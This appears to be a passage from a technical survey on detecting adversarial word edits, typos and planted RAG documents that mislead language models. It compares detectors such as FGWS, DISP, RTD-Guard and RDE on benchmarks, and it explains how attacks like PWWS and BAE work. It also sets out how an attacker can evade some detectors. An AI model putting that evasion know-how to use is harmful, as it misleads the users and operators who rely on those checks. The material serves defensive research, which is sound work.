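Requiring both intent and success gives researchers clean examples, but it can make a detector's alarms hard to score. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that a detector would raise an alarm while the classifier it protects stayed correct. The accuracy of three detectors fell by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the detector and the dataset. But Rusert defines the detector's task as saying whether an adversarial attack modified the text, and an attack had modified these texts, so by that definition the alarms were correct. In the worst case, a detector's accuracy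 on one set of film reviews fell to 3%. Its accuracy on the same texts is 97% if they are labelled by intent and the detector counts as a model that someone tried to mislead, so readers need to know the labelling rule to interpret either figure. Rusert's practical worry still stands under both rules, because a moderator who sees an alarm next to a correct classification may stop trusting the detector.

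### What "meaning-preserving" can and can't settle

Every rule except "any edit" needs a way to separate misleading edits from edits that change the information. The requirement that readers draw the same information from both versions can be strict or loose.

The loose version requires only that an edit leave the correct answer to a single question unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, uses this version and calls the correct answer the "should-be" output. Changing Anna Reyes's days from "Tuesdays and Fridays" to "Tuesdays and Thursdays" passes if the question is who the first doctor was. The same edit fails the strict version, which requires that an edit not change the answer to any question the text can answer. A detector that isn't given the question has to use the strict version.

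Neither version requires the edit to be invisible. The idea of adversarial examples comes from work on images, where a change can be too small for anyone to see. Morris and colleagues observe that text has no real equivalent, since a reader can always find the difference between two strings. They treat whether an edit raises suspicion separately from whether it preserves meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the sense of Shakespeare's line, but anyone who knows the sonnet will suspect that somebody changed it.

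Small edits can change meaning a great deal. Swapping two digits turns 1962 into 1926, and changing one letter turns "the clinic is now open on Fridays" into "the clinic is not open on Fridays". Le and colleagues cite an attack that misspells "dumb" as "dub", which is a different word. A reader can usually correct a misspelling if the result isn't a word or doesn't fit the sentence. But the sentence with "not open" is as plausible as the original, so the reader sees no error to correct, and a model that answers that the clinic is closed on Fridays has read the page correctly.

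A count of changed characters is therefore a poor test of whether meaning has changed. The usual alternative is to score the similarity of two texts with a model and set a threshold, but the model can also be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how, if the similarity model gives too high a score to two texts with different meanings, the attack reports a flaw in the target model when the flaw is in the similarity model. Such errors are probably more than occasional accidents. An attack tries many edits and keeps those that change the target's answer and pass the similarity test. Edits that change the meaning are likely to change the answer, so the search can favour cases where the similarity model is wrong.

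Whether BERT looks almost defenceless or fairly robust against synonym swaps also depends largely on how strictly one defines "the same meaning". The cautious attack in the experiments by Yoo and colleagues is a version of TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms. The cautious version uses the same search but raises the minimum similarity between the two texts from 0.84 to 0.98 and sets stricter limits on individual words and grammar. Its success rate against BERT is 11% for film reviews and 5% for news, compared with 99% and 81% for the original.

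Human judges are better if they are asked the right question. Morris and colleagues argue against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words matter. They instead ask judges to rate their agreement that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. Two well-known attacks averaged only 3.28 and 2.70.

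But an average can hide a change that few readers notice. If nine readers skim past a changed digit and answer 5, while a tenth notices it and answers 1, the average is 4.6 and the edit passes. For numbers, names and negations, one careful objection should outweigh nine quick approvals. It would be safer to have readers answer questions from each version and compare the answers.

Michel and colleagues offer a finer scale, from 0 to 5, whose upper half helps separate edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it. At level 3, the two sentences share the key information but differ in details. At level 4, their meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural, and at level 5 both sentences are also well formed. Typos that a reader can repair seem to belong at level 4. A detector meant to protect factual answers should treat only levels 4 and 5 as meaning-preserving, because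 level 3 would allow a changed date.

Changes in tone are harder to classify because whether they matter depends on the task. "DemocRATs" refers to the same people as "democrats" but adds contempt. That makes no difference to the question of who won an election, but contempt is part of what a classifier for hostile comments should detect, so a changed label may be correct. Even a perfect synonym can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of telling modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the answer but keeps the meaning.

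Facts, quantities, names and negations should always count as meaning, but whether tone counts should depend on the task. Tone should count when the system's output is supposed to depend on it, such as when a model judges sentiment, hostility or the urgency of a patient's message. A system that looks up who ran a clinic in 1962 can ignore tone.

### Which rule suits which use

Someone screening a corpus doesn't know what users will ask, and may not know which models will read the documents. That rules out labels that depend on the effect, so the intent rule fits best, with the strict version of "meaning-preserving". Although intent isn't visible in a document, whoever builds the training data knows which documents an attack altered and can label them. It's reasonable to leave out failed attempts that came out almost identical to the clean text. In use, a flag should prompt someone to look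 at the document, not count as proof that its author was dishonest.

A system that checks a single answer needs the effect rule, restricted to edits that preserve meaning, because a user who gets the wrong doctor's name is no better off if the typo was accidental. The system has the question and the model. It usually lacks the original document, but it can correct or reword the version it has and see whether the answer changes. This is the prediction-change comparison again, so it can show that an answer depends on the wording but not which of the two answers is right.

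An investigator looking into a past incident needs the combined rule, because the aim is to find out whether someone caused a particular error on purpose. The formal definition is also easiest to apply here, because a backup or version history may contain the original, the system's logs may contain the question, somebody has already noticed the wrong answer, and people can carefully compare two versions of one page. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the text, such as the account that made the edit and the other pages it changed. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model that gave the answer, since a newer one may read the same page correctly.

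## Choosing signals in the text: spelling, word choice and style

An operator who screens documents before any user has asked a question has little evidence except the text. Adversarial edits often leave traces in it, such as a misspelling, a word that doesn't suit its sentence, or a style that no longer matches the author's. Detectors that look for these traces need little compute, but text without adversarial edits also contains many such oddities.

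### Spelling

A dictionary check scores a document by the fraction of its words that aren't in a word list. The clinic page with typos has 33 words, counting the years. If the list contains common first names but not Harwell, Reyes or Lind, it lacks those three words and the four misspellings, so the page scores 7/33, or 21%. The original page has no errors but still scores 3/33, or 9%.

The threshold therefore has to be higher than the rate of names and jargon in honest documents, which varies a lot. A page about drug interactions or a list of football players can easily score higher than a misspelled page about a clinic. Skipping capitalized words would help, but the detector would then miss every typo in a name.

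Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, measured how often a spelling corrector raises false alarms. They altered words in film reviews and checked which words the corrector would change. When the edit was an extra letter, the corrector found 94% of the altered words, both in short review sentences (19 words on average) and in full reviews (262 words on average). In the short sentences, about half of the words it marked had been altered. In the full reviews only 4% had, so it marked about 22 unaltered words for every altered word it found.

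The difference comes largely from length, since a longer text has more unaltered words to mark by mistake. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves typos out of its experiments partly because spell-checkers often filter them easily. The older result suggests that this is only partly true, because a corrector can find typos easily but gives the operator little useful information if it marks 23 words to find one.

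Some typos also produce real words. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Old-form moviemaking at its best", where adding one letter changes "best" to "beast" and swapping two letters changes it to "bets". A dictionary check would miss both, just as it would miss "weak" in "the number of days in a weak". To catch these errors, a program has to consider the rest of the sentence.

People also misspell words deliberately, writing "republikan", "dirrrty" or "de-pres-sion" for emphasis or mockery. Le and colleagues point out that spell-checkers fail to correct many of these because they usually rely on a fixed list of common mistakes and limit how many letters may differ from the intended word. This matters more for repairing text than for detection, since a simple dictionary lookup still flags "republikan". But an operator may add common online spellings to the dictionary to reduce false alarms,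 and edits meant to mislead a model will then pass if they use those spellings. When Le and colleagues used their attack to respell about 3,000 offensive words, 56% of the results already occurred in a large collection of news comments.

Spelling is still worth checking because the test takes almost no compute and catches crude attacks. An encyclopedia page with typos in a fifth of its words, as in the GARAG experiments, would stand out. However, Cho and colleagues found that documents with fewer typos did more harm, and a spelling check gives a page with one typo the same score whether an attacker chose the typo or it was accidental.

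### Improbable words

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Suppose a text consists of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were picking each token from 20 equally likely ones. A detector computes the perplexity of each document and flags those above a threshold. It doesn't need access to the target model, because any language model can supply the probabilities.

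The averaging in the formula makes small edits hard to detect. Suppose an edit to a 100-token text with a perplexity of 20 makes one token a thousand times less probable. Ignoring the effect on later tokens, the perplexity rises to $20\times1000^{1/100}$, or about 21.4. Two documents on different subjects can easily differ by more than that without any tampering. In a ten-token text, the same edit would double the perplexity to about 40.

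Yoo and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to test whether perplexity could detect adversarial typos. For film reviews, with a median length of 161 words, the AUC was 0.55 or 0.64, depending on which classifier the typos targeted. For news items, with a median of 44 words, it was 0.71 for both classifiers. A better language model might improve on these results, but longer texts would still dilute the effect of the typos on perplexity.

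A detector can avoid the dilution by judging each word separately. Zhou and colleagues' system, DISP, does this with BERT, which computes a vector for each token from the words on both sides. A small classifier then uses the vector to predict whether someone altered the token. Zhou and colleagues trained DISP on random samples of edited text, then tested it on the same kinds of edits. In the table, "found" is the share of altered words that a program marked, and "correct" is the share of its marks that fell on altered words.

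| Text | Edit | Spelling corrector: found / correct | DISP: found / correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short sentences | Extra letter | 94% / 51% | 89% / 97% |
| Short sentences | Random word | 17% / 16% | 65% / 84% |
| Short sentences | Similar word | 16% / 15% | 55% / 48% |
| Full reviews | Extra letter | 94% / 4% | 51% / 92% |
| Full reviews | Random word | 18% / 1% | 39% / 52% |
| Full reviews | Similar word | 14% / 1% | 21% / 20% |

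DISP raises far fewer false alarms than the corrector, but in full reviews it finds only half of the extra letters. It does worst on words replaced with similar ones, the edits most likely to preserve meaning, and finds only about a fifth of them in full reviews. Zhou and colleagues took the replacements from the ten nearest words in an embedding space, where words are close if people use them in similar contexts. Such words need not be synonyms, as their example "Old-form moviemaking at its way" shows. DISP would probably find even fewer replacements that were true synonyms.

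DISP also needs examples of attacks to learn from. Replaced-token detection, the training task introduced in *ELECTRA* (2020), teaches a similar skill without any. Its purpose was to train general-purpose language models, and it works as follows:

1. Hide a random share of the tokens in an ordinary text, typically 15%.
2. Have one model, the generator, fill each gap with a plausible token.
3. Have a second model, the discriminator, estimate for every token the probability $p_i$ that it is a replacement.

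Let $r_i$ be 1 if token $i$ differs from the original and 0 if it doesn't. (A token that the generator happens to restore correctly counts as original.) Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce

$$L=-\sum_i\bigl[r_i\ln p_i+(1-r_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr],$$

which is small when replaced tokens get high probabilities and the others get low ones. Given the clinic page with "Its first nurse, Anna Reyes", for instance, the discriminator should learn to mark "nurse", because the next sentence mentions "a second doctor". The developers then discard the generator and keep the discriminator.

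Zhu and colleagues noticed that an attacker who swaps words leaves a text much like the ones ELECTRA's discriminator learned from. In one of their examples, a news item about an e-mail scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". With no further training, the discriminator ranked tokens from all three new words among the most suspicious, along with the unchanged word "chief" in the headline. In another item, it correctly flagged "Clockwork", which had replaced a child's name, but it also flagged pieces of "#39;", left over from a web page's code for an apostrophe.

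According to Zhu and colleagues, the least natural tokens in unedited sentences are typically proper nouns, rare entities and connecting words, so names are a problem here, as they are for a dictionary. RTD-Guard therefore hides the suspicious tokens and checks how the classifier responds, rather than treating a high probability as proof of an edit. The discriminator also has to support the document's language, so a multilingual collection would need one for each language.

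### Rare words

Attacks that swap in synonyms tend to choose rare ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared the words that several attacks removed from film reviews with the words they inserted. One attack, PWWS, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large database of word meanings. The words PWWS inserted were typically about seven times rarer in the classifier's training data than the words they replaced, even excluding inserted words that never appeared in that data.

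The gap was wider, about 25 times, when Mozes and colleagues picked both the words and their WordNet synonyms at random. So the rare words seem to come from using a thesaurus, not from trying to mislead a model. A student who uses synonyms to sound impressive would produce the same pattern.

The detector that Mozes and colleagues built on this finding, FGWS, puts common words back and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes:

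1. Find the words in the document that are rarer than some cutoff.
2. Replace each with the most common of its synonyms and near neighbours, if that word is more common.
3. Run the classifier on both versions, and flag the document if confidence in the original label falls by more than a set amount.

In symbols, if $f(X)_y$ is the classifier's confidence in label $y$ for text $X$, $X'$ is the version with common words, and $y$ is the label that the classifier chose for $X$, then FGWS flags $X$ when

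$$f(X)_y-f(X')_y>\gamma.$$

Mozes and colleagues show this with the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which their classifier rated positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier switched to negative, with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words. The classifier went back to positive at 99.9%, so its confidence in "negative" fell by about 56 points and FGWS flagged the phrase. (A human reader might also take a dimmer view of a comedy that is impertinent and smells.)

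FGWS did better than DISP in most of Mozes and colleagues' comparisons. On full reviews, with about 9% of clean texts flagged, FGWS caught 76% of the successful PWWS attacks, while DISP caught 66%. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught 34% to 90% of the attacks on full reviews, depending on the attack and the rate, and 32% to 67% of those on short reviews.

FGWS is likely to raise a false alarm when the predicted label depends on a rare word chosen by an honest writer. If a reviewer calls a film "mawkish" and FGWS substitutes "emotional", the label may change. FGWS is also likely to miss an edit when both the old and the new word are common, as when "treated" replaces "saw" on the clinic page. Mozes and colleagues tried limiting the attacks to replacements as common as the original words, which left so few candidates that the attacks became much weaker. They left open how well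 FGWS would detect attacks with a smaller difference in frequency.

An attacker who can test edits against the detector seems able to evade it. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) describes such an experiment on a news classifier, in which FGWS did poorly. The paper suggests this is because an attacker can use common words.

The last step of FGWS needs a target classifier, so the method isn't purely a test of the writing. Using it to screen documents for a RAG system would require a substitute for the classifier's label, such as a generator's answer to some question, and someone would have to choose the question.

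### A common test for perplexity and FGWS

Researchers need to test detectors on the same attacked texts to compare them fairly. Yoo and colleagues published a benchmark with texts from four collections: full film reviews, short film reviews, restaurant reviews and news items. They ran four attacks on four classifiers and stored the results because some attacks are slow. One combination took up to 44 hours for 5,000 texts.

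The attacks differ in where they get their replacement words. PWWS takes them from WordNet and doesn't check how similar the edited text is to the original. TextFooler picks words that are close to the original word in an embedding space, and TF-adj is a stricter version of it. BAE uses BERT to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence.

For the main test, Yoo and colleagues drew two separate samples from each collection. In the first sample, they attacked the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and kept the successful attacks as adversarial examples. They used the second sample as clean texts. About half of the resulting test set is adversarial. In an alternative version, the clean texts come from the same sample as the attacked ones, so the share of adversarial texts depends on how often the attack succeeds. For TF-adj on full film reviews, that share is about one in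 ten. Yoo and colleagues report the AUC and the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%.

In the RTD-Guard paper, Zhu and colleagues report the AUC of perplexity and FGWS on this benchmark, with BERT as the target (see table).

| Detector and texts | PWWS | TextFooler | TF-adj | BAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity, news | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.659 | 0.663 |
| Perplexity, film reviews | 0.695 | 0.751 | 0.685 | 0.650 |
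| Perplexity, restaurant reviews | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.627 | 0.665 |
| FGWS, news | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.729 | 0.716 |
| FGWS, film reviews | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.709 |
| FGWS, restaurant reviews | 0.910 | 0.876 | 0.823 | 0.703 |

The AUC of FGWS is about 0.91 against PWWS in all three collections and about 0.71 against BAE. This fits how the attacks choose words. PWWS can pick an obscure synonym, which is the kind of word FGWS is designed to detect, whereas BAE takes its words from BERT, which is likely to propose ordinary ones. Perplexity also does worse against BAE than against PWWS, presumably because a word that BERT rates as probable in a sentence will often be probable under GPT-2 too.

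At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS still caught 62 to 65% of the BAE attacks, which is better than one might expect from an AUC of 0.71. Perplexity caught only 18 to 24%, compared with 10% for flagging documents at random. The FGWS figures nearly match those Yoo and colleagues reported in 2022, so the drop is at least repeatable on this benchmark.

Attacks are harder to detect in very short texts. Yoo and colleagues found that FGWS caught only 35% of the BAE attacks on BERT in the short film reviews, which have a median length of 16 words. Attacks are easier to detect if they keep changing the text after the classifier has switched to the wrong label. When Yoo and colleagues ran two of the attacks until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, the AUC of both perplexity and FGWS rose by 1 to 6 points out of 100.

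Several features of the benchmark probably make the detectors look better than they would in use. A false positive rate of 10% would mean 100,000 false alarms in a collection of a million clean documents, and Yoo and colleagues say the standard should be stricter. The adversarial examples include only successful attacks. The clean texts are other texts from the same collection, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector can tell an attacker's synonym from a copy editor's. The target models are also old (BERT dates from 2018), and even the 2026 results don't cover generators that answer questions from documents.

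Many of the edits also fail to preserve the text's meaning. Zhu and colleagues show a news item about an Olympic race in which an attack changed "road cycling" to "routing bicycles" and "on Wednesday" to "on Domingos", the Spanish for "Sundays". A detector should flag text that odd. High scores on such examples are weak evidence that it would detect a careful edit, and the drop from PWWS to BAE suggests that more natural substitutions are harder to detect.

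### Style

Restyling can mislead a model without introducing unusual words. The restyled clinic page says that Paul Lind "came along as well and took the Fridays off her hands". Every word there is in a dictionary except Lind, which was also in the original, and none is rare enough to trigger FGWS. DISP and the ELECTRA discriminator detect words that don't fit their context, but rewriting the whole passage changes the context too, so every word can fit.

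If a language model does the rewriting, the adversarial version will often have lower perplexity than the original, because language models tend to write text to which other language models assign high probability. A detector that flags high perplexity would then be more likely to flag the original than the adversarial version.

None of the detectors discussed so far covers this case. DISP and FGWS deal with changes to single words or letters. Zhu and colleagues leave out attacks that rewrite whole sentences, arguing that such attacks seldom succeed and preserve meaning poorly. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) present a detector that hides words and has a language model fill them in again. They also leave out sentence-level attacks, because they consider the changes generally large and noticeable to people.

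Neither argument is convincing for documents that a model retrieves. A large change is easy to see next to the original, but a reader who has only the restyled page can't make that comparison. In the medical experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, a colourful tone changed the models' advice more often than typos did, though some of that effect may have come from added content.

Three other kinds of tool might help, although each has a different purpose.

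Authorship analysis compares a document with earlier writing by the same person, using habits such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "of" and "but". If the clinic's secretary has written forty plain, formal pages and the forty-first is chatty, the program could flag it. It would also flag a page that a new secretary wrote, one that a colleague edited heavily, and one that the same secretary wrote for a children's newsletter. The method doesn't work on a page by an unknown author, or against an attacker who has always written in the style that misleads the model.

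Detecting machine-written text is a more developed field. *StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each text, then measures how much the wording and the embeddings change. A classifier uses these measurements to label the original as human-written or machine-written. The method can also score separate passages, which could help if someone used a language model to restyle one paragraph of a human-written page. But it would also flag press releases polished with a chatbot, and it would miss a page that an attacker restyled by hand. As more people use language models for ordinary writing, such a flag becomes weaker evidence of an attack.

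Comparing a document with an earlier version seems the most promising approach because it isolates the edit. For the clinic page, the comparison would show that all three sentences changed while the names, years and days stayed the same. But good copy-editing also changes the wording and keeps the facts, so a detector that flagged every such revision would flag pages that someone had put into plain English, shortened or adapted for another audience. The comparison also requires a clean earlier version, although a search for near-duplicates might find one if the attacker added an altered copy and left the original in place.

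Of the three methods, only the comparison gives the operator the pair of texts needed to test the effect rule directly.

### What unusual writing can reveal

All the signals based only on the text measure how unusual the writing is relative to a dictionary, a language model's predictions or an author's habits. They don't measure the writer's intention or the effect on a particular model, so "doctro" gets the same score whether a volunteer or an attacker typed it, and whether or not it misleads the model that reads the page. FGWS partly accounts for the effect because it uses a classifier, but its result then holds only for that classifier.

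These limits matter less if adversarial edits are usually stranger than ordinary ones. The PWWS results show that a crude attack can produce such edits, but the BAE results show that the difference shrinks when an attack picks words that fit the context. Text signals are therefore more useful for choosing which words to examine than for deciding whether to reject a document. To find out whether a suspicious word affects the target model's output, the operator has to hide or replace the word and run the model again.

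## Choosing signals in the model's response

When an adversarial edit has only just changed a model's answer, hiding or replacing the edited words often restores the original answer. Doing the same to a few words of a clean text should make little difference. Several detectors use the size of this change as a score.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed RTD-Guard, give reasons to expect edited texts to be fragile. An attack typically tries substitutions until the label changes, so the edited text often ends up just past the decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels. Getting there usually takes several substitutions, and removing some of them may restore the original label. Clean texts should be more stable, because classifiers generally tolerate small random changes.

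Three news items in Zhu and colleagues' paper show the pattern. BERT labelled the originals correctly with 97 to 99% confidence. After the attacks, it labelled them incorrectly with 54 to 72% confidence. Hiding four or five tokens in each item restored the correct labels, with 96 to 99% confidence. The researchers chose these items as illustrations, so the results don't show how often the premise holds.

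### Deleting and hiding words

WDR, a detector from 2022, deletes words one at a time. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the method works like this:

1. Run the target classifier on the whole text and record its confidence.
2. Delete one word, run the classifier again and record how much the confidence changes. Put the word back and repeat for every other word.
3. Pass these changes to a second classifier, which decides whether the text is adversarial.

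In the doctored comedy review from the previous section, deleting "odoriferous" might push the label back towards positive, while deleting "romantic" would probably have little effect on it. The second classifier learns to recognize such patterns.

The drawback is that the method needs many runs. A news item of 44 words, the median in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, takes 45 runs, and a film review of 161 words takes 162. WDR also needs training data, because its classifier has to learn from examples of both adversarial and clean texts, although Zhu and colleagues list WDR among the methods that need none.

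GradMask, also from 2022, avoids the repeated runs by using gradients. A gradient measures how much the classifier's output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. GradMask computes the gradients for the predicted label, hides the one or two tokens with the largest gradients, then runs the classifier again and measures how much its confidence changes. Computing gradients requires the classifier's weights, so an operator can't use GradMask on a model available only through a company's interface.

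GradMask also has trouble distinguishing an attacker's words from words that legitimately affect the prediction. The words with the largest gradients may be the attacker's substitutions in a doctored review, but in a clean one they are words like "delightful" that express the reviewer's opinion, and hiding them changes the prediction too. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask's performance dropped as they hid more tokens, mainly because it flagged more clean texts.

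RTD-Guard uses a different way to pick the words. ELECTRA's discriminator, the model trained to spot replaced tokens, picks out the ones that look out of place, whether or not they matter to the classifier:

1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard hides the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The target classifier runs once on the original text and once on the version with hidden tokens.
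4. RTD-Guard squares the change in the classifier's confidence and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09.

If $c$ is the label that the classifier chose for the text $x$, and $x^m$ is the version with hidden tokens, the score is

$$S=\bigl(f(x)_c-f(x^m)_c\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the classifier's confidence in label $c$. A threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3 in confidence.

The news item about an Olympic cycling race gives a worked example. After an attack had replaced eleven of its words, BERT labelled it "science and technology" with a confidence of 0.63. RTD-Guard hid five tokens, and BERT then labelled it "sports" with a confidence of 0.98. That left at most 0.02 for "science and technology", so the score is at least

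$$(0.63-0.02)^2\approx0.37,$$

which is well above the threshold. Six of the attacker's eleven words were still visible, including "decorating" for "medal", so in this case RTD-Guard didn't have to find every edit.

Squaring the change doesn't affect how the texts rank, so it has no effect on the AUC, but it does ignore the direction of the change. FGWS flags a text only if confidence in the original label falls, while RTD-Guard also flags one if hiding the odd tokens makes the classifier much more confident. A clean text with several distracting names could therefore trigger a false alarm.

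The method of replacing suspicious tokens seems to matter little. On news items, Zhu and colleagues tried deleting them, replacing them with a marker for unknown words, and having a language model fill the gaps. The AUC stayed between 0.963 and 0.984 across all versions and attacks. The discriminator can also be small. One with 14 million parameters reached an AUC of at least 0.95 in every test.

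### Looking for unusual hidden features

RDE (robust density estimation), which Yoo and colleagues published along with their benchmark, neither hides nor deletes anything. It relies on a different premise, that an adversarial text produces hidden features unlike those of ordinary texts. These features are the numbers in the classifier's last layer before it computes the label scores, 768 of them in BERT's case. The preparation has three steps:

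1. Run the classifier on its own training texts and record the features.
2. Compress the features to a smaller number of informative combinations, with a technique called kernel principal component analysis.
3. For each label, fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the compressed features, using the texts that cluster most tightly so that outliers don't distort the fit.

For a new text with compressed features $z$ and predicted label $k$, RDE then computes how probable such features are:

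$$p(z\mid y=k)\propto\exp\left(-\tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the distribution and $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely the features spread in each direction. RDE flags texts that have a low probability under this distribution.

The spread of each feature matters as much as the distance from the centre. Suppose there are only two features, centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The exponent is −½ × 9/4, or about −1.1, for a text at (3, 0), and −½ × 4/0.25, or −8, for a text at (0, 2). The second text is closer to the centre, but its features are about a thousand times less probable because ordinary texts hardly vary in the second feature.

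The compression is necessary because of this sensitivity. The 768 raw features barely vary in some directions, so a trivial difference there would make a text look very improbable. On restaurant reviews, a simpler detector that fits the distribution without compressing the features or excluding outliers got an AUC of 0.65 to 0.66, while RDE got 0.94 to 0.96.

RDE doesn't need adversarial examples, so it is attractive when the operator doesn't know what attack to expect. It requires access to the classifier's hidden features and to clean texts, ideally those used to train the classifier.

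### How the four detectors compare

Zhu and colleagues ran all four detectors on the Yoo benchmark, with BERT as the target. The table covers the same four attacks and three collections as the results for perplexity and FGWS. It gives true positive rates at a 10% false positive rate, and the last column gives the time for 2,444 news items.

| Detector | AUC | True positive rate | Access to the classifier | Runs per text | Time |
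| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WDR | 0.953–0.975 | 91–100% | Confidence scores | One per word, plus one | 384 s |
| GradMask | 0.937–0.982 | 91–100% | Weights, for gradients | Two, plus gradients | 168 s |
| RDE | 0.944–0.980 | 84–99% | Hidden features | One | 64 s |
| RTD-Guard | 0.965–0.989 | 96–100% | Confidence scores | Two | 35 s |

RTD-Guard had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 tests, and RDE had the highest in the other. The four methods are close enough in accuracy that the choice between them would probably depend on how much access to the model and how much compute each one needs. RTD-Guard needs little of either, because it uses only confidence scores and two runs.

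The advantage over signals in the text alone is much larger. BAE picks words to fit their context, so its substitutions can look natural, but they can still leave the model's prediction fragile. These four detectors caught 90 to 99% of BAE's adversarial texts, while perplexity caught only about a fifth at the same false positive rate.

But these results cover only word substitutions against a BERT classifier. Zhu and colleagues didn't test RTD-Guard on typos, for which its limit of five tokens could be too low. If a tokenizer splits each misspelling into two or three tokens, the four typos on the clinic page take up eight to twelve, and RTD-Guard would hide only about half of those tokens. Raising the limit might solve this, but that would need testing. Restyled text poses a different problem, because it may not contain any individual tokens that look out of place.

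### Where the premise can fail

An attacker can keep substituting words after the label changes. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for the right label and converts the total $t$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The original text has a total of 4, each substitution lowers it by 1, and hiding a substituted word raises it by 1 again. RTD-Guard hides five of the substituted words.

| Substitutions | Wrong label, before hiding | Wrong label, after hiding | Score | Above 0.09? |
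| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 73% | 2% | 0.51 | yes |
| 10 | 99.8% | 73% | 0.07 | no |

When an attack makes ten substitutions, hiding five of them leaves the text as altered as it was after the weaker attack, and the model still misclassifies it. RTD-Guard therefore misses the more damaging attack.

Real classifiers don't add up evidence this neatly, and the operator can respond by hiding more tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that RTD-Guard's performance held steady or improved when they hid more. More substitutions may also make a text easier to detect, as Yoo and colleagues found with FGWS. But FGWS has no fixed limit on how many rare words it replaces, so their finding may not apply to RTD-Guard.

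Attacks that stop early also make it hard to tell what a detector has learned. In the three news items, BERT was at least 97% confident about the clean texts and at most 72% confident about the edited ones. A detector could separate these by flagging texts the classifier is unsure about. Zhu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this rule, so it's unclear how much the more elaborate methods add. A fair test would include edited texts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence and clean texts it is unsure about.

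The other half of the premise, that clean texts are stable, depends on the task. In clean texts, the discriminator tends to pick out names. Hiding them does little harm when a model is judging whether a review is positive, because other words express the opinion. But on the clinic page, the discriminator would probably pick out "Reyes", which is the answer to the question. Hiding it would remove the answer whether or not anyone had edited the page, so RTD-Guard's way of choosing words might cause many false alarms in a RAG system.

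Even where the premise holds, fragility doesn't show that an edit was deliberate, because correcting an accidental typo can reverse a label just as easily. Response signals therefore fit the effect rule for labelling better than the intent rule. They also detect little when an attack fails, because there is no changed label to reverse.

### From labels to written answers

A classifier has a fixed list of labels and a confidence for each, but a generator can word the same answer in many ways. The probability of a particular answer $a$, made up of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

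$$p(a\mid d,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(a_i\mid d,q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

A detector could hide words in the document and measure how this probability changes, but the result can mislead. Here are invented figures for the question about the first doctor.

| Answer | Full page | One harmless word hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Anna Reyes" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Dr Anna Reyes" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "It was Anna Reyes" | 0.1 | 0.2 |

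The right doctor gets a total probability of 0.9 in both cases. But applying RTD-Guard's formula to the exact answer "Anna Reyes" gives (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16, which would trigger an alarm. A detector for generators has to group answers that mean the same thing or measure something other than the probability of one string. It also needs a question, which an operator who screens documents in advance doesn't have.

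Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, gets around the missing question by asking the generator to summarize the retrieved documents. The detector then measures three properties of the response:

- the activations in the generator's last layer
- an embedding of the summary, computed by a separate small model
- TokenSAR, an entropy-based measure of how uncertain the generator was while writing

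Levi tested this on HotpotQA, a collection of questions with supporting documents from Wikipedia. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. For each question, it first summarized up to ten combinations of five clean documents, and these summaries set a normal range for each indicator. Levi then replaced the clean documents one at a time with planted ones written to support a wrong answer, until the planted documents were in the majority. A statistical test for outliers flagged a case if any indicator fell outside its normal range.

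The detector missed 486 of 2,496 cases (19.5%) both when the generator wrote a summary and when it answered the attacker's target question. If this result holds up, an operator could screen documents before any user asks a question. TokenSAR alone caught all 2,010 detected cases, so the other two indicators added none. They may still be useful as a substitute, since an embedding of the summary is available even when a company's interface hides the model's probabilities.

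Catching 80% of planted documents means little without a false positive rate, which Levi didn't measure because there were too few clean combinations. An outlier test will flag some clean cases by chance, and checking three indicators makes this more likely. The operator also needs known clean documents on the same subject as the suspicious ones.

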